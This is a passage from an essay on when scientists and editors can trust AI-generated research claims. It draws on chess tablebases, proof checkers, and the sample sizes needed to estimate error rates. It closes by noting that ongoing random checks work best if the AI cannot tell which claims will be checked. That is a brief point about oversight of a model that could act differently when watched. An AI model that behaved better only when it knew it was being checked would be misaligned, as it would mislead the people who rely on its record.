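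The study tests whether models can identify which research is worth doing, not whether they can find mistakes. Readers used AI to find problems in Masullo's 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis within hours. A person can check each reported mistake by looking at the line in question, but has no similar way to check a verdict that one proposal is more promising than another. Journals therefore have better grounds for using AI to look for errors than for letting it decide what to publish.

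### From chess endgames to science

The chess results might still seem to support a general policy of deferring to AI. The argument would go like this:

1. Computers contradicted experts about some chess endgames, and the computers were right.
2. They were right because computers judge such questions better than people do.
3. AI systems that make scientific claims share this advantage.
4. So when AI and scientists disagree, people should defer to the AI.

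The first premise is true, although the refuted verdicts get more attention than the many that tablebases confirmed.

Thompson's chess program determined whether two bishops beat a knight by working through every position in the endgame, not by judgment, and other people's programs later produced the same results. Computations without such checks are less convincing. Lam's search for a projective plane was also meant to be exhaustive, but some of its intermediate counts were probably wrong.

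The third premise fails for most scientific claims. A language model does not examine every case before proposing a theorem or a drug, and the sign error in OpenAI's papers shows that it can be wrong. Mathematicians believe the Riemann proof because several proof-checking kernels accepted it, which would be just as good a reason if a person had written the code. The kernels are comparable to the tablebase, while Claude is more like an analyst with an unusually good idea. No such kernel exists for checking claims about a new material or drug.

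The conclusion would go too far even if all three premises were true, because people who defer to a computer about a fact still have to decide what to do about it. FIDE, for example, accepted that some wins take 223 moves but still restored the fifty-move limit.

### Trust based on a record

A defender of AI can reply that this sets the standard too high. People rarely check every claim they rely on. Doctors act on blood tests without repeating them, and Hardwig pointed out that researchers build on colleagues' results that they could not check. If an AI system has been right about thousands of similar claims, its record is evidence about the next one, even if nobody can say how it reached that claim.

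This is a good reply, and it does not depend on chess. But a record justifies trust only under certain conditions, and few AI systems meet them yet.

To measure how often AI-generated claims are right, record keepers have to count every claim, or a random sample chosen before anyone knows the results, and check each one independently of the system that made it. The A-Lab's own software classified its products, so its 41 successes could not serve as an independent record of its accuracy. OpenAI's count of attempted problems is a start, but a record of accuracy would also require outsiders to check a random sample of the papers.

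The sample of checked claims has to be large enough for the intended use. If a source is wrong in 1 percent of its claims, someone who checks 299 random claims will still find no mistakes about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. So it takes about 300 checked claims with no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. A laboratory choosing molecules to test can tolerate more mistakes than a hospital choosing treatments, so it can rely on a much smaller sample.

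The new claims also have to resemble those in the record. A model that is reliable about short proofs in combinatorics may not be reliable about long ones in geometry, and difficult claims are often the ones people most want to delegate and have the fewest checked examples of. The record also may not apply to a new version of the model. In the rerun of *TASTE*, newer models did worse than the best model had three months earlier, so an editor who had relied on the earlier score would have trusted them too much. Whoever uses the record therefore has to keep checking a random sample of new claims, and the AI should not be able to tell which ones they will check.
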